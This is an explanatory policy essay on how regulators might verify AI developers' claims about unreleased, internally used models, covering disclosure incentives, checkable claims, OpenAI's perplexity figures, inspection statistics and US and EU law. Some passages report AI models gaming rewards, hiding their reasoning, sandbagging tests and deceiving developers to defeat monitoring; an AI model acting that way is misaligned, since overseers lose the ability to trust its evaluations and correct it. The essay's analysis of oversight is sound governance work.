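# Verifying AI developers' claims about capabilities they have not released

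## Why unreleased models leave a regulator without its usual evidence

AI developers train models that nobody outside the company can buy, test or observe in use. An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, even if its developer already does. Outsiders learn about these models mostly from the developers, through published reports, interviews and occasional leaks. Verifying a developer's claim about an unreleased model means checking whether it is true without relying on the developer's word alone.

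In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in a routine risk report that its internal system "Model 2" outperformed Claude Mythos 5. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) called Mythos 5 the company's top public model and added that readers could not try Model 2. Three months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerous and growing gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, says staff at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) for internal use only. Another summary, Business Today's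 *Stop training new models* (2026), describes the unreleased models as "far more capable" than the public ones. A regulator has nowhere to look up how much more capable they are, or at which tasks.

### How a frontier model is made

A developer begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, software slightly corrects the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

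During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Staff can load and test each one, so the company may have a fair idea of how good the finished system will be long before anyone else does. An outsider at this stage might notice a new data centre but cannot see the model being trained there.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and follows instructions poorly. Many of its capabilities are unknown even to its developers until someone elicits them, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get the best performance the model is capable of.

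Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, typically for passing a test. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, insiders worry that this teaches advanced systems to game the rewards, and that the models increasingly conceal their reasoning. A system that has learned to game tests can score above its real ability. A score can also understate ability because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by the model, whether or not the developer arranged it.

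Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they often keep a version without that training for their own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes these "helpful-only" models, which comply with every query and which developers withhold from the public to prevent misuse. Someone who asks the released version for help with a cyberattack and is refused learns very little about whether the model has the skill. Test results also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and number of attempts. A company's private harness may be much better than any a customer can assemble.

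A developer can have a capability that the regulator has not seen at any time from a model's first useful checkpoint to its release. After release, unseen capabilities can still exist in the helpful-only version, the developer's private harness and the checkpoints of the next model.

### Internal deployment

Developers use models for their own work, such as research or coding, between training and release, sometimes for a long period. This use is called internal deployment, and it includes the use of models that are never released publicly. In a 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, treat internal deployment as a subject for governance in its own right.

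The primer gives two reasons why companies might release less as their models improve. First, researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that could do their work might be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. In the primer's example, a company goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Second, if the leading company can use its lead to get further ahead, selling access to its best model gives competitors a useful tool, and publishing the model's scores shows them what to aim for.

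The evidence for this in April 2025 was thin, as the authors acknowledge. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Nobody outside the company could have checked this claim at the time, and it would be hard to check now. Much of the rest of the argument relies on forecasts by chief executives, who have their own reasons for making them.

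Later evidence fits the first half of the primer's argument better than the second. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", along with the company's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that the jump in productivity had moved some product plans forward by six months. Both figures come from the developers themselves. OpenAI did then release Astra, so the advantage of keeping a model private has not yet outweighed that of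 selling it.

There is some dispute about which systems the concept covers. Stix and colleagues count a system only while it is available exclusively to the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They worry that the narrower definition leaves out public models doing safety-critical work. Their broader definition seems right for an auditor of internal safety. But the narrower one picks out the harder cases for a regulator trying to learn what a developer can do that nobody has seen, since outsiders can at least test a public model.

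An internal model also keeps changing. Customers want a stable version, so a developer has to freeze, name and document what it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers face no such pressure with models used internally. Staff can fine-tune a model on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and split it into variants that develop separately. A description that was accurate in January may be wrong by March, even if nothing resembling a launch has happened.

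### What release normally tells outsiders

Internal deployment produces none of the information that reaches a regulator about models on sale, whatever the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper list the sources of that information: market entry, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors.

The most obvious evidence a regulator lacks for an unreleased model is independent benchmark results. Once a model is available, anyone with an account can run a standard test on it and compare the result with the developer's. Rivals do this too, and they have the money and motive to find weaknesses. Prices provide cruder evidence, because customers eventually stop paying for a model that cannot do the job.

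Use at scale also reveals things the developer did not know. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but its use in hospitals showed that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it was in effect relying on diagnoses that physicians had already made. Internal figures can therefore be badly wrong without anyone having lied. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan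 and Kapoor, notes that the spread of AI companions and the harms of sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers.

A regulator's usual evidence requires access to the model, with a partial exception for outputs that people can check without it. According to Yeni Şafak, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence that someone at Anthropic, with some system, can do remarkable mathematics. It would not show how much of the work the mathematician did, how many attempts failed, or what the same model can do in biology or computer security.

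### Governing by effects

A regulator could reasonably reply that it does not need to know what models a developer has in its laboratory, because it can wait for products and watch what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for something close to this. They divide a technology's progress into the invention of methods, innovation (the products that companies build with those methods), adoption by people and firms, and diffusion through society. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric dynamos were in service for nearly forty years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and that policy should concentrate on monitoring use and failures, on rules for particular sectors, and on resilience, which is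 society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

A regulator can rely on its usual evidence when the developer and the user are separate. When a developer is its own only customer, it invents the method, builds the product and adopts it internally, so there is no outside buyer, such as a hospital committee, to slow the purchase and no customer to complain in public. This hardly matters for most internal uses. If a model writes better memos for Anthropic, the public loses little by not hearing of it. AI research is the important exception, because the hidden work produces a stronger model, and the effect reaches the market only when that model is released. By then, outsiders cannot tell how much the previous model contributed to the improvement. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment for this reason.

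Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI development already relies heavily on AI and that its automation will probably keep rising gradually, without a single moment of takeoff. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months", given wide commercial access and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That may well be true of announced models, though GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI is already long for "a few". For models that developers never announce, the estimate is an assumption, because the comparison can't include them.

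The opposing camp expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research. Members of both camps set out the disagreement together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Whichever camp is right, the evidence will appear first inside a handful of companies, in how much research their unreleased models do and how much that speeds up the research. A regulator therefore doesn't have to expect rapid acceleration to have a reason to check developers' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count transparency requirements and whistleblower protections among the policies worth having however AI turns out.

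### Reasons to overstate and to understate

If developers had no reason to shade the truth, their own accounts might do. They have reasons in both directions.

Investors pay for capabilities they expect but cannot yet buy. Recursive Superintelligence, a company with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to build AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Nothing suggests that it misled anyone. But a company without a product raises money on its description of what it will build, so it has an incentive to make that description impressive. Impressive claims also bring prestige and help recruit researchers, who want to work with the strongest models.

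Developers have at least as much reason to understate their models' capabilities as to overstate them. Some legal duties begin at a threshold of training compute or risk, and a developer just below it avoids them. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company is open, competitors may learn of a new pretraining run well before release or speed up their own internal research in response, and that news of models working with little human oversight may bring public or regulatory scrutiny. Advertising a very capable internal model also increases the risk that someone will try to steal it. Charnock and colleagues weigh these risks against the trust a company earns by leaving a record that others can later hold it to. That trust is a real benefit, but it probably takes longer to help the company than a funding round does.

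A company can face both pressures at once over the same model, and give investors an ambitious account of it and the regulator a modest one. Some statements serve both purposes. Calling a model "too powerful to release" admits that it is dangerous but is also good advertising, so it is hard to tell whether the company is disclosing a danger or promoting the model.

A completeness claim is a developer's claim that it has declared everything relevant, for example that it has no model stronger than the ones on its list. This is harder to test than a claim about a particular model, because there is no model for a tester to ask for. A company could understate its position by leaving one model off the list and reporting accurately on all the others.

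### Who holds the missing evidence

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold nearly all the evidence: the weights, the training logs and the evaluation records, which are the stored prompts, outputs, settings and scores from each test. Regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, have legal powers over developers, but these have gaps where a model never leaves the company. Government testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have technical staff who examine models, mostly by agreement with the companies. Non-profit evaluators such as METR do similar work and have begun to study unreleased models. Some of their staff have served as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Cloud providers rent chips to many developers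 for training and know how many a customer used and for how long, but not what for. Employees use the models every day and may know of ones that the company has not declared. Mills reported employees' fears about such models.

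## Turning a developer's statement into a claim that can be checked

Before a regulator asks for evidence, it needs a claim that evidence could prove wrong. Anthropic's disclosure that Model 2 outperformed Claude Mythos 5 is too vague to check unless the company adds which tests it used, which checkpoint of Model 2 it ran, how many attempts each model had, and how large a gap counts as outperforming. Without those details, two honest inspectors could read the same records and disagree about whether the claim was true.

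Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The last question matters because a claim can be unsupported even when the developer reports the test result accurately. For example, a developer might correctly report that its model did badly on multiple-choice questions about virology, then conclude that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

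### How often outsiders can check published claims

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It uses a six-field rubric to score whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. Claims failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to the materials needed to repeat it.

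Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to give a reliable figure for the industry. The reasons for failure are more useful to a regulator than the percentage, because each reason has a different remedy. A regulator can send an ambiguous sentence back for rewriting and ask for the missing test settings. Access is harder to get, since it requires a legal power or the developer's consent.

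A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found somewhat better results using a looser standard. It examined 412 claims from 68 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face) and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. It rated 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. A claim can have good support that nobody can reproduce, so the 38.1% doesn't conflict with Chaudhury's 21%.

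### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is a score, such as 70% on a named test. An inspector can confirm it by running the same checkpoint on the same questions in the same harness and getting about the same score. If the inspector uses 200 fresh questions of equal difficulty, chance will typically move a score of 70% by about three points, so both sides should agree beforehand how large a difference refutes the claim. The inspector should also ask how many times the developer ran the test, because publishing only the best of ten runs misleads readers even if that score is reported accurately.

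A developer may instead claim that a capability falls below a threshold, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain grade of cyberattack unaided. One success refutes this claim, but failures support it only to the extent that the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), so an attacker who can try a thousand times might still succeed. That 3% bound applies only to the harness and prompts the testers used. Better elicitation might raise it, and it would be meaningless if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To make the claim checkable, the developer therefore has to specify the tasks, the harness, the hours spent on elicitation and the success rate that counts as crossing the threshold. The claim is then only that the model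 did not cross the threshold under those conditions, which is weaker than saying it cannot but can be tested.

Claims about the rate of progress need at least two measurements, made in the same way at different dates. They usually also need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Sottiaux's statement that Astra moved some product plans forward by six months implies a comparison with a schedule that OpenAI never followed. The best evidence would be a dated plan from before OpenAI's staff had the model, compared with what they then finished and when. Even if the difference were six months, there could be other explanations, such as extra hiring. Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by Claude models raises similar problems. A claim of progress is doubtful if the developer changed its definitions partway through the series, or if the gain disappears on tasks that stayed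 the same.

A claim that an unreleased model beats a released one can be hard to check, because the public may not have access to the version being compared. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees that the company had a stronger pretrained base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relies on a report by Business Insider, quotes him as saying that Microsoft made the comparison "privately and confidentially". The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI*, identifies the model as MAI-Base-2. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the comparison Microsoft published covered only open-weight models, in internal tests. Customers could not have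 checked Suleyman's claim by using GPT-5.6 Sol, because they get the model after further training and he was comparing base models. An inspector would need to run the same tests on both base models. The claim about compute would have to be checked separately, because test scores don't show how much compute each company used.

The last claim is the completeness claim, that the developer has listed all its models. A single undeclared model would refute it, but to confirm it, an inspector would have to search everywhere such a model could be. The inspector would first have to decide whether a helpful-only version of a listed model counts as a separate model, and whether the same is true of a checkpoint from an unfinished run, a variant that one team fine-tuned for its own use, or a model that a partner company trained on the developer's behalf.

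### Why absence is harder to prove

When a developer says its model can do something, a regulator can ask for a demonstration, and a developer that told the truth will usually be glad to give one. A developer has no equivalent way to show that a model can't do something, or that no other model exists. An honest developer and one with a hidden model can submit identical lists of models and identical clean test results.

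The incentive to understate capabilities makes this worse, because a company hoping to avoid scrutiny has the most reason to distort the claims that are hardest to prove. Overstatement is easier for a regulator to deal with, though it may be more familiar to investors.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which deals with disclosures about training data, advises lawmakers not to require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create processes to support verification. Applied strictly, that advice might stop a regulator from asking developers to state that their disclosures are complete. The regulator should probably still ask, because a signed, specific statement makes it harder for a developer to call a missing model an oversight and gives an employee who knows of the model a particular claim to contradict. But the regulator should treat the signature itself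 as weak evidence that the disclosure is complete.

A claim is easier to check when it is narrow enough that someone could search for a counterexample. An inspector would not know where to start with "We have no stronger model." A better version would be: "Between 1 January and 30 November 2026, neither the company nor any subsidiary carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, apart from the six listed here." The period is fixed and the company had a finite number of chips, so an inspector can compare the list with what the chips were doing. But the statement would still be true if the developer had greatly improved a listed model with a better harness, or with further training below the limit.

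### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by a measure called perplexity and agree on limits to development based partly on it. He gives OpenAI's own values since GPT-3.5, which developers normally keep to themselves. The post is a good exercise for a regulator because the claim is a number with an exact definition and part of it concerns a model that outsiders can't use.

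A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To compute log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one looks up the probability the model gave to each token that really did come next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results:

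log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 2.303. They add up to 3.324, and more than two thirds of that comes from the last token. Dividing the total by four gives a log-perplexity of 0.831, where lower is better.

OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that when the company moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Raschka's caption for OpenAI's chart mentions an internal model alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog *thezvi*, describes a further gap between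 that model and GPT-6.2. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. If a drop of a few hundredths can bring new capabilities, a measurement error of that size matters too.

If OpenAI told a regulator that its internal model scored 0.73, the regulator would have to settle several questions before it could check the score.

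An inspector needs to know which checkpoint the company measured, and whether it was the base model or a version with further training. Developers can report the two separately, as Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* does. Unless the claim is tied to a specific model file, the company could run the inspector's test on a different checkpoint from the one it measured.

The dataset has to stay fixed too. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI used a "fixed, held-out snapshot" of its internal codebase. Held-out means that the developer kept the text out of training. Outsiders without the snapshot can't reproduce any of the values. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it held out little data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. An inspector could look into Ord's worry directly by splitting the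 files into parts and checking whether each gives the same curve.

A model's score also depends on its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer might cut a 1,200-byte file into 300 tokens and another into 400. If two models predict the whole file equally well, with negative logarithms adding up to 240, the first scores 0.80 per token and the second 0.60. The second seems far better only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this effect. The total of 240 equals about 346 bits, so both models score 0.29 bits per byte. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort comparisons across the change, but it wouldn't explain the steep improvement in 2026 unless the company changed tokenizers again.

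Leakage is the hardest item to rule out. If the held-out code, or a near-copy of it, was in the training data, the model may be remembering the answers. Company code is especially prone to this because programmers copy it between projects and keep many versions of the same file. An inspector would have to search the training data for near-copies, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* warns that significant technical barriers remain to verifying what developers disclose about such data.

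Once those points are settled, the inspector only has to run the checkpoint over the dataset on OpenAI's premises and recompute the average, which does not require OpenAI to hand over the weights.

Even a correct perplexity value could mislead a regulator. Pachocki concedes that developers use different datasets and training mixtures, so their values are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible value, and near that floor, small improvements would accompany larger jumps in ability. The most damaging limitation he concedes, for a regulator, is that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz points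 out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. The tokenizer may explain some of that, but a regulator who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress of those years.

In the post, Pachocki also describes a steep acceleration in progress in 2026. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Rerunning the old and new models would test whether the acceleration happened, but testing his explanation would require records of who or what came up with the ideas.

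Microsoft then gave its own figure. Suleyman, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that MAI-2 Base, apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2, had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He called the two companies' numbers "directly comparable" because they use the same tokenizer. He placed the model "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more modest than the claim of "stronger" five weeks earlier. The later claim is also much more specific, and an inspector with both models could check it quickly. However, Microsoft obtained the result by testing its own model. Exame notes that Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. An inspector should therefore ask whether any OpenAI code entered the training data, though nothing reported so far suggests that it did.

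Suleyman calls this shared access to a dataset a special case and suggests that other developers may need bits per byte and new evaluation sets. There is also no limit to enforce yet. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

### How much a clean result should change a regulator's mind

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a stronger model that it hasn't declared. All numbers from here on are invented. Now imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, of which 300 have a hidden model and 700 don't.

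Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers have a hidden model, and a regulator tests the model that each developer submitted. All 700 honest developers pass. So do 270 of the 300 concealing ones, and the other 30 fail because the submitted model contains traces of a stronger system that helped to train it. Of the 970 developers that pass, about 28% have a hidden model, compared with 30% before the test. Even if the test was expensive and thorough, the regulator has learned almost nothing from a pass about whether a developer has a hidden model.

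Suppose the regulator returns to the original assumption that 30% of developers have a hidden model, but uses a compute reconciliation, which compares the computing power a developer had with the training runs it declared. This check catches a hidden run 60% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of honest developers. It therefore clears 120 of the 300 developers with a hidden model and 665 of the 700 without one. The chance of a hidden model after a clean result is 120 out of 785, or about 15%. An alarm is much more informative, since 180 of the 215 developers that trigger one, or about 84%, have a hidden model.

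How much a clean result shows depends on the 60% catch rate, which a regulator will rarely know well because it never hears about the runs it missed. It could measure the rate with an exercise in which a cooperating developer conceals a real training run and inspectors who know nothing about it try to find it. Until someone does that, the regulator should work out the answer for a range of catch rates. If the check catches only 20% of hidden runs, a clean result lowers the 30% estimate to about 27%.

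If each reconciliation missed hidden runs for unrelated reasons, a second clean result as strong as the first would lower the 15% to 7%, and a third would lower it to 3%. But suppose the 120 concealing developers passed because they left the run out of the ledger they gave the inspectors. A second team reading the same ledger would pass all 120 again, along with the same 665 honest developers, and the chance would stay at 15% however many teams read it.

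A developer's risk report, evaluation records and executive interviews may all be based on one team's spreadsheet. Press reports can also share a single source. Mint and IT之家 both reported Suleyman's October claim, but both relied on Business Insider, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

It helps to have a source that the developer doesn't control. Suppose a cloud provider's billing records would expose half of the 120 developers that altered their ledgers, and would raise no false alarms. Of the 725 developers with a clean result from the provider, 60, or about 8%, would still be concealing something.

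## What the law lets a regulator demand

The AI laws in California and New York require developers to report on their models but give no one the power to check the reports. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials test a model themselves, though it is debatable whether this applies to a model that never leaves the company.

The table compares the main mandates, including a federal order that President Trump revoked and a California bill that never became law.

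| Mandate | Trigger | Duty to report on unreleased models | Power to inspect or test | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, with a proposed Commerce Department rule (order revoked January 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large computing cluster | Yes; the rule would have required it quarterly | None in the rule, but the underlying statute allows subpoenas and inspections | Criminal liability under general federal law |
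| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost over $100 million | Yes, with duties starting before training | Annual outside audit | Fines tied mainly to harm or imminent danger |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
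| New York RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53, plus registration of the company | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Strictest duties begin above 10²⁵ FLOP | Disputed | Documents, source code, weights and tests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

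### The federal order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered models still in training, whether or not the company planned to release them. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company that was training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about the work, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models that learned mainly from biological sequences.

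In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, companies would have notified the department of any qualifying training run that was under way or planned for the next six months, and they would have had 30 days to answer its questions. They would also have declared any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, so officials could have compared the list of clusters with the list of models. Neither California nor New York now requires developers to list their clusters.

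The proposed rule did not provide for inspections, but the Defense Production Act lets the president subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so the department might have been able to check a report it doubted. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime that carries up to five years in prison. This approach was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. Since then, federal access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements.

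### California and New York

California first tried to pass a stronger law than the one it ended up with. SB 1047, described in an analysis for the California Legislature as a regulatory framework for the largest and most powerful models, would have put duties on developers before they began training. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the unredacted audit report to the state's Attorney General on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its size and cost thresholds could give the public a false sense of security and would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

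A year later Newsom signed SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, even if it has released nothing.

California's duties on internal use apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that never sells its models may have no revenue. Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million without a product, could spend that money on a training run above the law's compute threshold and still not have to give California a summary of the risks of using the resulting model internally.

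A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A developer that uses an internal model to do most of its research would not have to mention this unless it thought the arrangement contributed to such a risk.

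SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would apply to a developer that hid a dangerous test result, but probably not to one that exaggerated a mathematics score to impress investors. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but the act sets no fine for them.

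SB 53 does not let officials enter a developer's premises, run tests or compel the developer to hand over documents. Developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigator can demand it under another law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the changes legislators made before passing the bill include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding the good-faith exception, and making the assessments of internal models confidential instead of public.

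New York's RAISE Act requires frameworks and transparency reports that *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as identical to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is stricter than California's law in a few places. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer needs the state's agreement to report less often than quarterly, and it has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states also cover a kind of incident that is useful for verification, in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

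New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but the act does not list models among the required contents. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could try to use these powers to require an inventory of every frontier model, released or not, though a developer might argue in court that this goes beyond what legislators intended. A company that files false information pays $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, or $365,000 a year, which is a very small amount for a large developer.

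Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors can choose which records to examine or must work from files the developer selects. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors for misconduct. Both bills would give the state some control over auditors, but auditors would still need access to the models.

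### Europe's power to test

Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as a chemical attack or a loss of control over the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to its guidance, the Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as capability tests, user numbers and access to tools.

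Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can first require documents and further information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows a test to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. That panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

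The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request extensive access, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should stop the company from collecting their test questions. It can also appoint outside experts, after reviewing any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

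These powers matter most for claims that a capability falls below a threshold. An evaluator with access to the weights can do its own elicitation, including further training, instead of relying on the developer's. But the powers apply to a particular model, and Article 92 does not provide for a general search of a company's servers for models it has not declared.

EU fines are also far larger than those in the United States. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If the company thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught if it lies, its expected fine could be as much as €120 million, compared with $200,000 for California's $1 million fine. A developer might gladly pay $200,000 to keep a valuable model secret.

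Article 101 applies these fines to incomplete answers as well as false ones, which is useful for checking completeness claims.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models "before release", but the Act does not use that phrase. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market, and it is unclear whether a model that only employees use meets that condition.

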